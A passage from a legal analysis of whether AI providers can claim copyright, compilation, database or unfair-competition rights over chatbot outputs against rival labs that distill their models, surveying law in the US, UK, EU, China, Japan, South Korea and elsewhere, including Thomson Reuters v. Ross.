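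Repeal wouldn't settle the question in other countries either. The U.S. Copyright Office lists nearly identical wording in Hong Kong and New Zealand, and a similar rule in India that names the person who causes the work to be created. As in the UK, it is unclear how these rules apply to generative AI. Mondaq's *UK Government Report on Copyright and AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed* wrongly describes the provision as absent from every other country's copyright law.

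Chinese courts also start from human authorship, but some have found it in prompting. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in Li v. Liu that copyright covered an image that Li had made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Li had selected over 150 prompts and then made further adjustments, and the court saw his personal expression in the result and named him as the author. The decision doesn't bind other courts. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, refused protection for a designer's Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, so no one owned copyright in them. The designer couldn't produce adequate records of the creative process, and the court found too little original contribution in the prompts.

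Distillation looks more like the second case. Li worked at length on one image, whereas a distiller collects thousands of answers, sometimes using ready-made prompts like those Chi and colleagues used. It would be hard to find anyone's personal expression in one of these answers, so in China, too, most of them probably belong to nobody. A distiller who worked on an answer as Li worked on his image would probably own it.

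An older Chinese case comes closest to a victory for a provider. In 2019 a court in Shenzhen ruled that the technology company Tencent held the copyright in a stock market article that its Dreamwriter software had produced. But Tencent's own staff had chosen the data, the template and the conditions for publishing that kind of article. Anthropic's staff make no comparable choices when a customer asks Claude a question.

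Other jurisdictions take a similar approach. South Korean guidance limits copyright to a person's creative changes to an output, or to their creative selection and arrangement. EU member states told the Council of the EU in 2024 that an output qualifies for copyright only if the human input was significant. Under Japan's guidelines, the relevant factors are the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among results and later human edits, so a user who works hard at prompting may have a stronger claim there than in the United States. All of these approaches would favor the user over the provider.

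### Terms that give outputs to the user

The main providers also give up whatever rights they might have in outputs. In the terms in force in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic assigned to the customer all of their rights in outputs, "if any", and Google told developers using Gemini that it would not claim ownership of generated content. An assignment of this kind transfers any copyright the provider already had but can't create one.

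Anthropic made its assignment of rights in outputs conditional on the customer's compliance with its terms, which also forbid using Claude to build competing models. A distiller who breaks that rule may therefore never receive Anthropic's rights. The condition matters only if Anthropic was the first owner. In the United States there is normally nothing to own, and on the likelier readings of British and Chinese law any copyright belongs to the user from the start. The condition would matter if, for example, a British court decided that the provider had made the "necessary arrangements".

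Even if a provider proved that a reply was protected by copyright, that copyright might belong to the distiller. The resellers in the 2026 allegations complicate ownership, because the account holder that accepted the terms and the lab that wrote the prompts may be different companies. The provider would have no claim to the text whichever of the two owned it.

### Why providers don't claim ownership

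The lack of a valid copyright only partly explains this. A company can easily reserve rights that may turn out to be worthless, and a provider could even require users to assign it any copyright they hold in the output.

Customer demand better explains why providers give users ownership of outputs. A company that uses Claude to write software or advertising wants to own the result, and would hesitate to buy from a supplier that kept a claim on it. This gives providers a strong reason not to claim all outputs, but not to avoid making an exception for distillers. Anthropic's conditional assignment shows that a provider can draft something close to such an exception.

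Giving up ownership of an output does little to protect a provider if the text is defamatory or infringes someone's copyright, because liability for a harmful statement doesn't generally depend on who owns the copyright in it. Fear of that liability may also lead providers to give up ownership, but it explains their choice less well than it seems to.

The most awkward problem for providers is that authors and publishers have sued them for training on copyrighted works. In the United States, the providers rely on fair use, an exception that permits some copying without a license, and a distiller could make almost the same arguments. A provider could answer that a distilled chatbot competes directly with the original chatbot in a way that a chatbot may not compete with a novel, and that such competition weighs against fair use. But it would then have to argue in one case that training harms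 the owner's market while playing down such harm in another.

Technology companies have also told the government that outputs don't need this protection. Google wrote to the Copyright Office that AI systems "do not need an incentive to create", and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wrote that the hope of copyright in outputs drives very little innovation, if any. The Office agreed that no new right was necessary. It reasoned that developers can already protect their machinery and software with patents, copyright and trade secrets, and that they benefit from being first. Distillation weakens the last of these reasons because it can shorten the advantage of being first.

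When the Copyright Office recommended against changing the law, it was answering a worry that AI businesses would move to countries with stronger copyright in outputs. Its discussion of competition doesn't mention distillation. The lawyers Hulse, Newby and colleagues therefore read too much into the recommendation when they say, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, that the Office rejected legal change even as a response to foreign distillation. The recommendation is evidence that Congress has no immediate plan to protect outputs, but not that anyone considered distillation and dismissed it.

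### Code and weights

A provider has a much stronger copyright claim to the software that trains and runs its model than to the model's outputs, at least where people wrote that software. Its claim to the weights is less certain. Hulse and colleagues point out that copyright protects expression, while a model consists mainly of numbers. A training algorithm sets those numbers, so the human-authorship rule could also weaken the claim.

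Black-box distillation copies neither the teacher model's training code nor its weights. The distiller never sees the code, and the student model has its own weights, often different in number and arrangement from the teacher's. Hulse and colleagues doubt that enough of the teacher's expression survives in the student to make it a derivative, or adapted copy. Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, also concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe US copyright.

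Monash Lens compares distillation to reverse engineering, the study of a finished product to learn how it works. In Sega v. Accolade and Sony v. Connectix, US courts allowed companies to copy game software temporarily to build compatible products. A distiller's copying is easier to defend, because it copies only the model's answers, while those companies had to copy the protected code itself and justify that as fair use. The comparison is weaker on access, because Monash Lens assumes lawful access and Anthropic alleges fraudulent accounts. Such fraud may support other legal claims, but it doesn't make an answer without a human author copyrightable.

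## Collections of outputs where the law asks for originality

A collection, which lawyers call a compilation, can have its own copyright even when nothing in it does. Someone who picks thirty old poems for an anthology may own copyright in their selection and order, though anyone may reprint the poems. A provider that has no copyright in any single answer could therefore try to claim copyright in millions of answers together. Such a claim depends on whose creative choices shaped the collection. Most of the law on such claims comes from disputes over telephone directories and law reports.

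### Feist and the telephone directory

In Feist v. Rural, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, Rural was a Kansas telephone company that published a directory of its subscribers' names, towns and numbers. Feist, which published directories covering much larger areas, asked Rural for a license to use the listings and copied them anyway when Rural refused. Four of the fictitious subscribers Rural had planted in its directory appeared in Feist's, so Rural could easily prove the copying, but the Court still ruled for Feist.

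The Court held that copyright requires originality, meaning that the author created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. Nobody creates a fact, so anyone may copy facts. The Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had protected directories as a reward for the labor of compiling them. A compiler can own only an original selection or arrangement. Rural had listed all its subscribers in alphabetical order, which the Court considered too obvious to be original. The selection may not even have been Rural's, since state law required it to publish the listings.

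Where the law requires originality, the money a provider spent building its model doesn't help it protect a collection of outputs, however large the sum. Proof of copying doesn't make an unoriginal collection protectable either. A provider could plant unusual patterns in its replies to detect copying, much as Rural planted fictitious subscribers in its phone directory. Those entries proved that Feist had copied Rural's listings, but the Supreme Court held that the copying was legal.

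Even a creative compiler gets only what the Court called "thin" protection. A competitor may reuse the contents as long as it doesn't copy the original selection or arrangement.

Nobody owns facts, and under the human-authorship rule nobody owns a chatbot's answers either, but a person can make a protected compilation out of them. Kris Kashtanova wrote a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and illustrated it with Midjourney. In 2023, the Copyright Office registered the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures.

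### Who chose the prompts

In a distillation campaign, the distiller is in Kashtanova's position because it chooses the prompts and discards the answers it doesn't want. Anthropic itself describes these choices when it alleges which skills each of the three labs was after. If the selection of a training set is creative enough, the distiller owns the copyright in that selection and could sue another company for copying the set.

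Many training sets wouldn't be original enough to qualify for protection. A distiller that takes a public dataset whole has selected very little, and a program that drops every answer above a certain length applies a rule, much as Rural did when it listed its telephone subscribers alphabetically. If a set doesn't qualify, no one owns it as a collection, which doesn't help the provider.

The provider has its own collection, the log of every exchange on its servers. But the log is complete and in chronological order, so it has the same weakness as Rural's directory. The distiller also takes only its own exchanges from the log, and its questions determined which exchanges those were.

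One of a provider's better arguments is that its filters select the outputs, since they block some requests and replies under a policy that people wrote. A court would probably reject this, because removing a few harmful exchanges and letting everything else through involves little choice about the rest. Another is that the provider's staff choose the model's training data and the examples of good behavior it learns from. Those collections may well be original, but a distiller never sees them, so it can't copy their selection or arrangement.

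A provider would have a real claim if its staff picked several thousand answers, organized them by topic and published them, and a distiller then copied the whole set. None of the 2026 allegations describes copying of this kind.

### Compilations outside the United States

China's Copyright Law likewise protects a compilation of data only if the selection or arrangement is original. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about how much creativity a compiler needs, and a few of their cases resemble distillation more than Feist does.

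In Canada, the publisher Tele-Direct claimed copyright in the listings of its Yellow Pages, separately from the look of the pages. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against it in 1997 because it had arranged the listings in its industry's standard way. In CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada set the general test for originality. A work must come from its author's use of skill and judgment, which must be more than mechanical but need not be creative. The Court found that a publisher's compilation of judges' decisions met this test, as did headnotes, the short summaries that editors add to decisions. The publishers still lost because the library had copied their material fairly, for lawyers' research.

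The Canadian test, which requires skill and judgment, is easier to pass than the American one. But the skill and judgment must go into the work in which the provider claims copyright, and the provider's engineers use theirs to build the model. For a set of prompts and answers, the relevant skill is again the distiller's.

India's Supreme Court chose a standard between the two in Eastern Book Company v. Modak (2007), requiring skill and judgment with a minimum of creativity. The company published law reports, and competitors had copied its edited versions of judgments onto CD-ROMs. The Court held that copyright did not protect corrected errors and added formatting, but did protect the division of judgments into numbered paragraphs and the marking of where judges agreed or dissented. Small editorial decisions can therefore receive narrow protection. A provider whose staff annotated answers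 by hand might get similar protection for the annotations, but ordinary replies have none.

Australian law is the most favorable to distillers. In 2002 a federal court protected telephone directories because of the labor that went into them. The High Court moved away from that approach in IceTV v. Nine Network (2009). IceTV's television guide reused the times and titles of Nine's programs, and the High Court found no infringement because Nine had expressed them with so little originality. In Telstra v. Phone Directories Company (2010), the Federal Court considered directories produced by a computer system that stored subscribers' details and applied rules for laying them out. Many people worked with the system, but the court found that none of them had authored the finished directories, because software had mostly determined their form. The appeal judges agreed.

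An AI provider is in a similar position to Telstra, since its staff control an automated process and don't shape the text it produces. Its case is arguably weaker, because Telstra's staff entered and checked the data in the directories, while nobody at Anthropic reads a reply before Claude's customer gets it. The same reasoning could defeat a distiller's claim to own its training set if software did nearly all of the filtering and sorting.

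In the EU, the leading case is Football Dataco v. Yahoo (2012). The organizers of English and Scottish professional football claimed copyright in their fixture lists, which took a lot of skill and work to draw up. The EU's Court of Justice held that copyright protects a database only if the selection or arrangement of its contents is the author's own intellectual creation, the result of free and creative choices. Skill in creating the data, such as deciding which teams play on which day, doesn't count, because this copyright covers only the database's structure. UK law uses the same test for databases.

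This fits a provider's situation almost exactly. Nearly all of its work goes into producing the answers, which are the contents of the collection, and almost none into choosing or ordering them. (The EU and the UK also have a separate database right, for which originality is not required.)

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Providers are most likely to cite *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a case about legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a research service whose editors write headnotes for each judicial opinion. Ross built a rival search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million opinions. The opinions have no copyright, but Ross needed examples to teach its program which passages answer which questions. Thomson Reuters had refused to license Westlaw to Ross, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an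 AI Model on Copyrighted Content…*, and Ross got around the refusal by hiring another company, LegalEase.

LegalEase wrote about 25,000 training memos. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw linked to the headnote. Ross's program then learned from the memos which passages answer a question well.

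This looks a lot like distillation, because a company turned a competitor's product into pairs of questions and answers and trained its own product on them. An important difference is that a distiller supplies its own questions. Ross's questions came from Westlaw, so Ross copied its competitor's choice of what to ask as well as its judgment about the answer.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled in 2023 that a jury should decide on originality and fair use. He postponed the trial two days before it was due to start, and reversed himself in February 2025. After comparing 2,830 headnotes with the memo questions and the underlying opinions, he found that for 2,243 of them the question was so close to the headnote and so unlike the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. In his opinion, available on FindLaw, he held that Ross had infringed all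 2,243, except any whose copyrights had expired.

Headnotes often stay close to the judge's own words, and Ross argued that they were therefore not original. Bibas compared the editor to a sculptor, writing that "chiseling away the surrounding mass" expresses the editor's view of what matters in an opinion (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025). By this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes the opinion word for word can be original, because the editor chose what to quote. Bibas also found originality in the selection and arrangement of the headnotes as a group (Skadden, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, 2025).

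On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his ruling. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Westlaw's editors had to decide which legal issue each headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state them concisely. These decisions showed the minimal "creative spark" that copyright requires, according to the opinion as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work…* (2026).

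The appeals court said much less about compilations. It had agreed to consider whether Westlaw's Key Number System, which sorts points of law by topic, is original. That system is the clearest example of an original arrangement in the case. But Ross never challenged the system's originality in its briefs, so the court did not address the question.

### Why the court rejected fair use

Fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it gives the material a new purpose. ROSS Intelligence (2025), which never showed a headnote to its users, argued in its opening brief that it had transformed the headnotes by using them to train a search engine, and that it had used an insubstantial share of them.

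The Third Circuit called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best". Training was only an intermediate step toward a research service that did what Westlaw does. Ross also openly sought to compete with Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing the two services and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched.

The court also found harm to a market for training data. Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own AI search function, and the court wrote that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes that line and concludes that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That conclusion is too broad, because the court's own summary of its decision rests on Ross's plan to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and the similarity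 of their purposes. A company that trained on headnotes to build something unrelated to legal research would have a better defense.

The argument about a market for training data is also partly circular, because an owner can describe almost any unlicensed use as a lost license fee. The law professor Matthew Sag, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), criticized Bibas for giving market effect priority over the other factors, contrary to recent Supreme Court decisions. But Sag thought the finding of market harm might still be reasonable, since Ross had set out to build a substitute for Westlaw.

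In April 2026, the Third Circuit agreed with a trial judge in ASTM v. UpCodes that an online platform's copying of building codes was probably fair use, as Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports. Ross's lawyer opened oral argument in the same court by saying that the UpCodes decision required a summary reversal, according to the transcript from the Third Circuit (2026). The cases differ, however, because people have to be able to read a building code once it has become law, while headnotes are not binding and the opinions they summarize are already free.

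Ross has asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. If they decline, the ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, could follow it but wouldn't have to.

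### The objection from merger

Copyright doesn't cover ideas, but some ideas have only one or very few practical wordings, so owning the wording would in effect mean owning the idea. The law professor Pamela Samuelson explains in *Reconceptualizing Copyright's Merger Doctrine* that courts then treat the idea and its wording as merged and leave the wording free for everyone. Dave Hansen argues in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got this rule wrong. The Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), a group of companies that supported Ross in the appeal, had also argued that merger rules out copyright in individual headnotes.

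Westlaw's own instructions to its editors support the objection. A headnote should be accurate, generally follow the court's language and, where possible, stay within 800 characters. Each requirement reduces the number of acceptable wordings. If a judge writes that facts are not copyrightable, an editor has hardly any other way to summarize the point. A copyright in that headnote would come close to a copyright in the legal rule itself, which belongs to the public.

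Thomson Reuters (2025) replied in its brief that the headnotes had not merged with facts and that industry convention didn't dictate them. Bibas's selection of the 2,243 headnotes supports this reply. He kept those where the memo question followed the headnote and differed sharply from the opinion, so the judge who wrote the opinion and the editor who wrote the headnote had worded the same point differently. This doesn't settle the matter, because two wordings are still very few.

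The disagreement is largely about how to define the idea. If the idea is whatever is important in a passage, editors can choose different issues and facts and will write very different headnotes, but if it is one rule at a particular level of detail, they have little choice left. The Third Circuit's reasoning fits the broader definition because it counted the choice of issue and facts as part of the editor's creativity. That reasoning is convincing for a headnote that includes the facts of a case, but much less so for one that restates a rule in a single sentence, where the merger objection is strong.

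Even if courts began to accept copyright in AI-written text, the merger doctrine would limit a provider's rights, because it denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A distiller could therefore freely copy the solution of an equation or a three-line sorting function. Merger would rarely allow copying a reasoning trace of thousands of words, since it could be written in many ways, and traces are often what distillers most want.

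### How far the ruling would help a provider

On fair use, a provider suing a distiller could use most of the Third Circuit's reasoning. Ross lost even though it never displayed a headnote, which would weaken a distiller's argument that its student model writes new answers and seldom repeats the teacher's. A distilled chatbot may also be a closer substitute for the original than Ross was for Westlaw, because it gives users the same kind of answer that the provider sells, whereas Ross gave them passages from opinions. The leading labs could also claim harm to a market for training data, since they train cheaper models on their own models' outputs, just as Thomson Reuters trained its own search function on headnotes.

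A distiller could argue, as Ross could not, that a student model that writes new text on any subject transforms its training material far more than Ross's program did. Montgomery-Reeves noted that the program was not generative AI, since it only retrieved existing text. It is uncertain how much this argument would help against a direct competitor. Lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reach in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

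LegalEase was an intermediary between Ross and Westlaw, as resellers allegedly were between Chinese labs and Claude. But Ross didn't dispute on appeal that it was responsible for what LegalEase did, so a provider relying on the ruling would still have to establish that a lab is responsible for what its reseller did.

Fair use is a defense to infringement, so it matters only once a provider has shown that it owns a copyright. Thomson Reuters could show this because people wrote its headnotes. Editors made each decision that the court counted as creative, from the choice of issue to the wording. When Claude answers a question about a judicial opinion, no person makes any of these decisions.

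The court found originality in what Westlaw's editors did within the company's guidelines. This weakens the argument a provider might make that the written principles and examples it gives its model are much like those guidelines. If guidelines alone made someone an author, a customer who writes a detailed prompt would have at least as good a claim as the provider, and the Copyright Office has rejected that claim.

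Suppose Thomson Reuters had published the same headnotes, but a language model had written them and no human had edited them. Ross's copying and its competition with Westlaw would be the same, but the individual headnotes would almost certainly have no US copyright. Thomson Reuters could still claim the Key Number System and any selection of headnotes its staff had made. A model provider has no equivalent claim to a distiller's collection of outputs, because the distiller chose the questions.

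Even a provider that found some protected text among its outputs would face practical problems of scale and registration. Bibas compared fewer than 3,000 headnotes, one at a time, with questions and opinions, while Anthropic's February allegations cover over 16 million exchanges. US law also generally requires an American owner to register a work before suing over it, and applicants must disclose and exclude substantial AI-generated material. Thomson Reuters had a registered copyright in Westlaw, but a provider would first have to separate whatever people had written from the rest.

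Providers also have a reason to hope that courts read the ruling narrowly. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, treats the ruling as a warning to companies that train generative models on other people's work (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). The authors and publishers suing the providers can usually prove human authorship, so they are better placed than any provider to use the ruling.

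## Collections of outputs where the law protects investment

Some countries protect a collection of data because someone spent money on it, even if nobody made a creative choice. The EU and the UK do this with a database right, while Japan, South Korea and China restrict unfair ways of taking a competitor's data. At first sight these laws suit an AI provider better than copyright does, because the provider can easily show that it spent a lot of money to produce a chatbot's answers even though it can't name a human author for them.

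Suppose a provider's chatbot writes 16 million answers on request, about as many as in the allegations reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The provider never assembles the answers into a catalogue, and a rival collects them through false accounts and trains a competing model on them. No court is known to have decided such a case, so any conclusion must be inferred from statutes and from rulings on other subjects, such as horse races and job advertisements.

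### The EU database right

The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) lets the maker of a database stop others from taking all or a substantial part of its contents. The right applies whether or not the database or its contents qualify for copyright. It lasts 15 years from the 1 January after the maker completes the database. A substantial new investment in the contents starts a new term, so a maker who keeps updating a database can keep the right for much longer.

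The Directive defines a database as a collection of independent works, data or other materials that are arranged systematically or methodically and can be accessed individually. In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice that, under this definition, each item must keep its informative value when separated from the others, and there must be some technical means of finding it.

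Each of the 16 million answers makes sense on its own, so the answers are independent materials. But the chatbot generates each answer only after the rival asks a question, so there is no existing collection to take it from. This is probably enough to defeat the claim.

A provider could instead claim that its log is a database. It may well be one if staff can search past exchanges by account and date. The Court of Justice has held that a copier can infringe the right without consulting the database directly, so the claim doesn't necessarily fail because the rival never had access to the log. A provider might also argue that the model itself is a database because it stores what it learned in training. That argument is weaker, because a single weight has no informative value on its own.

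### Creating data and obtaining it

The maker must also have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The leading case on this requirement is *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*, from 2004. The board, which then governed British racing, spent about £4 million a year assembling a database of horses and races. William Hill, a bookmaker, used the lists of runners on its betting website without the board's permission.

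The Court of Justice held that "obtaining" means seeking out and collecting materials that already exist, so money spent on creating them doesn't count. The board itself decided which horses would run in each race, so the cost of drawing up those lists was a cost of creation. The Court decided three cases about football fixture lists the same way on the same day (European Court of Justice, *Neither the Obtaining, Verification nor Presentation of the Contents*, 2004). England's Court of Appeal applied the ruling against the board in July 2005 (SCL, *Court of Appeal Cuts Back the Legal Protection for Databases*, 2005).

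The ruling is a serious problem for a provider because nearly all of its spending goes into creating answers. The other two kinds of investment, verification and presentation, don't solve this problem. Verification means checking the accuracy of materials in the database, but the Court excluded checks made while creating the materials. That would exclude filters that review a draft reply before the customer gets it. Presentation means arranging the contents and making each item accessible. A provider spends money on making each reply readable, but that doesn't organize a collection of replies.

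A provider's best response is that some answers contain information that already existed. In *Football Dataco v Stan James* (2013), England's Court of Appeal held that a company paying people to record goals and other events at football matches had obtained data rather than created it, since the goals happened whether or not anyone wrote them down. A provider could likewise say that the solution to an equation was true before its model found it. This argument has some force for a bare answer, but little for the reasoning trace that leads to it, because the text of the trace did not exist until the model wrote it.

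A provider also spends heavily on collecting training data, which is a much clearer case of obtaining. A large set of documents that its staff assembled and organized could qualify for protection. But a rival that queries the model receives new text, and would have to extract a substantial part of the original documents from the model to infringe the right in that set.

The creation rule doesn't exclude every AI product. For example, a company that uses a language model to answer questions about existing court decisions could have a database right in the searchable index it built, because it invested in obtaining the decisions. The right wouldn't cover the sentences its model writes.

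### Extraction and harm to the investment

Infringement requires extraction or re-utilization. Extraction means transferring all or a substantial part of a database's contents to another medium, by any means and even temporarily. Re-utilization means making all or a substantial part of those contents available to the public. Copying answers into a training set would be extraction if the answers came from a protected database.

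Whether 16 million answers are a substantial part of the log depends partly on the log's size. If the provider had handled a hypothetical two billion exchanges in the same period, the rival's share would be 0.8 percent. A small share can still be substantial in quality, but the Court held in the horse-racing case that quality depends on the maker's investment in that part. The data's value to the copier is irrelevant, so it wouldn't matter that the rival had chosen the best answers for training.

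The Directive also forbids the repeated and systematic extraction of small parts if it conflicts with normal use of the database or unreasonably harms the maker. This rule prevents a copier from escaping liability by taking one item at a time, as a distiller does. It applies only to databases protected by the right.

In 2021 the Court of Justice made harm to the maker's investment a condition of infringement. CV-Online ran a Latvian website with job advertisements. Melons ran a search engine that copied those advertisements to its own server, let users search them together with advertisements from other sites, and linked to the originals. The Court held that Melons was extracting and re-utilizing the contents of CV-Online's database. But CV-Online could prohibit this only if it threatened the company's chance of earning back its investment through normal operation of the database. The Court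 left the Latvian court to decide whether there was such a threat.

Earlier rulings had mentioned harm, but the Court now made it the main criterion for balancing a maker's interests against those of users and competitors. It observed that services like Melons help people find information and support competition. The law professors Derclaye and Husovec call the judgment seminal in *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0* and write that the right's first two decades "do not offer the most encouraging results".

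Losing customers to a distilled chatbot counts as harm only if it damages the provider's investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, and a provider that spent its money on creating answers has little such investment to lose. The provider would also struggle to show that the rival had reduced the income from operating the log as a database, because it earns money by selling new answers and doesn't sell access to old ones.

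### Who can own the right

The maker is the person who takes the initiative and bears the risk of investing, which excludes subcontractors. The Directive gives the right to nationals and residents of EU member states, and to companies formed under a member state's law that have their registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the EU. If a company has only its registered office there, its operations must also have a genuine and continuing link with a member state's economy. Other makers qualify only if the EU has concluded an agreement that covers their databases.

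The EU has no such agreement with the United States, so Anthropic and OpenAI don't qualify. An Irish subsidiary that only sells their services to European customers would not be the maker, because the American parent took the initiative and the risk. The Directive refers to "makers or rightholders", so the parent might try to transfer its right to the subsidiary, but this is doubtful because the parent may never have had a right to transfer. Mistral, a French provider, would meet the nationality rule but would still have to show an investment in something other than creating answers.

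The EU rule could favor a distiller. A European company that pays to collect and check millions of chatbot answers might count as the maker of that collection and have a database right in it. This would depend on whether a court treated the answers as existing materials that the company obtained or as materials created at its request.

A provider that fails to qualify for the right has slightly more freedom to restrict use of its database by contract. The Directive voids contract terms that stop lawful users of a published database from taking small parts of it, but the Court held in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* that this limit doesn't apply to databases the Directive doesn't protect.

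The UK has almost the same right, under its Copyright and Rights in Databases Regulations 1997. Since January 1, 2021, new databases qualify only if their maker is British, or a company or resident with the required connection to the UK. The UK and the EU no longer grant their rights to each other's companies, and neither grants them to American providers. Google DeepMind, the London-based developer of Gemini, might have a better chance, but a court could decide that its American parent took the financial risk.

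The horse-racing ruling remains part of UK law because it predates the UK's departure from the EU. *CV-Online* came afterward, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it. A British court could therefore apply a less demanding test of harm, but this would matter only to a provider that had already overcome the rule against counting the cost of creation.

### Data provisions in Japan and South Korea

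Japan and South Korea base protection on the competitor's conduct. Since July 2019, Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act has protected "shared data with limited access", as the official translation calls it. This is technical or business information that a company accumulates in a significant amount, manages electronically and regularly provides to particular people. A typical example is map or sensor data that subscribers access with a password. The category excludes trade secrets, which have their own rules.

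The Act forbids obtaining such data by theft, fraud, duress or other wrongful means, and using or disclosing data obtained that way. It also forbids some misuse by people who received the data properly. The Act has no nationality rule like the EU's, and no rule against counting the cost of creating data.

In the example, paying customers with accounts would count as particular people, and opening accounts under false identities looks like fraud. But here too, the law protects data the provider has accumulated, and the provider supplies each customer with a few newly generated answers. It may accumulate all the answers in a log, but it doesn't supply the log to anyone. A court could decide that a large stream of answers is enough, but the wording fits a stored dataset much better.

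Even if a provider won in court, the student model might stay on the market. Japanese law restricts the sale of some products made with stolen trade secrets, but it has no similar rule for products made with limited-access data. A provider could ask a court to stop the rival from using the answers, but stopping the rival from selling a model it had already trained would be harder.

South Korea added a similar provision to its unfair competition law in April 2022. It covers technical or business information that a company accumulates and manages electronically in a considerable amount, provides to particular people as part of its business, and doesn't keep secret. The provision prohibits taking this data by deception or unauthorized access. In some cases it also prohibits supplying tools for bypassing technical protections, which could affect anyone who sells such tools to distillers. It raises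 the same question about accumulation as the Japanese provision.

South Korea has a second, broader rule against using the results of someone else's substantial investment or effort for one's own business in ways contrary to fair commercial practice. These results don't have to be data. In 2020, the Supreme Court applied the rule to Golfzon, which had recreated real golf courses in its simulators without the course operators' consent. The Court treated the overall image of a course as a result of the operators' investment.

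This is the more promising Korean claim, since the provider does not have to show that it had a stored dataset. It could argue that its model's answers are the result of its investment and that using false accounts is contrary to fair practice. However, the Supreme Court has also said that the result must not belong to the public domain. A distiller would reply that the answers do belong to it, because they have no copyright and the provider lets customers use them as they like.

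South Korea's Copyright Act also gives database makers a five-year right based on investment. A foreign maker can generally claim this right only under a treaty, so an American provider can't count on it.

### China's data clause

China, home to most of the companies accused in 2026, revised its Anti-Unfair Competition Law, effective October 15, 2025. *Anti–Unfair Competition Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) compares the old and new texts. The new third paragraph of Article 13 forbids a business from using fraud, coercion, or other improper means, such as getting around or breaking technical management measures, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. The ban applies only if the conduct also harms the other business's lawful interests and disrupts market competition.

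China's amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law doesn't mention distillation. China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) criticizes the legislature for giving no guidance on it.

*Interpretation of the "Data Clause" of the Anti-Unfair Competition Act*, by the lawyers Feng, Deng and Xue (2026), explains how courts are likely to apply the new paragraph. The claimant has to show that it controls the data, obtained it lawfully, and has a competitive interest in it because of its own investment. The court then looks at how the defendant obtained the data and what harm followed. According to Feng and colleagues, the law protects an interest in controlling and using the data, rather than ownership of it. This helps a provider that has assigned its rights in outputs to customers, although a court might also see the assignment as a sign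 that the provider had given up control.

A provider's evidence is strongest on improper means. In an earlier case, a company sold a social network's data through its own interface. The Guangdong High People's Court found that the company had acted improperly by disguising its program as many real users of the network and cracking the addresses of the network's data interfaces. A court in Ningbo reached a similar result in a case that the Supreme People's Court published as a model in April 2026. Huanqiu's *绕开电商平台风控机制爬取知名电商平台数据 法院判赔500万* (2026) reports that a price-comparison company imitated ordinary shoppers to get past an online marketplace's controls and intercepted some users' cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. The court awarded 5 million yuan, a quarter of what the marketplace's operators had sought.

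Thousands of false accounts that spread their requests to avoid detection look much like this. A provider wouldn't need sophisticated defenses either. Feng and colleagues cite the scholar Kong Xiangjun, who argues that a measure need only make clear that the holder forbids taking the data. They also mention the opposing concern that platforms could decide on their own who gets data if every breach of their rules were unlawful.

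It is less clear that the provider "lawfully holds" answers it has not yet written. The marketplace had a stock of product data before anyone copied it, whereas the provider in the example generates each answer only when the rival requests it. If the provider logs the answers, it holds them from then on. The law also forbids improper *use* of data, so a court that wanted to protect the provider could find grounds to do so.

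In another case, the Guangzhou Internet Court held that a cloud gaming company could collect players' account and game data with their consent, even though another company owned the game. The players had the leading role in creating that data, and collecting it didn't interfere with the game. A rival could argue that it likewise had the leading role in creating a model's answers because it wrote the prompts. But the cloud gaming company didn't bypass any protections, and a model contributes far more to an answer than a game company does to a record of someone's play.

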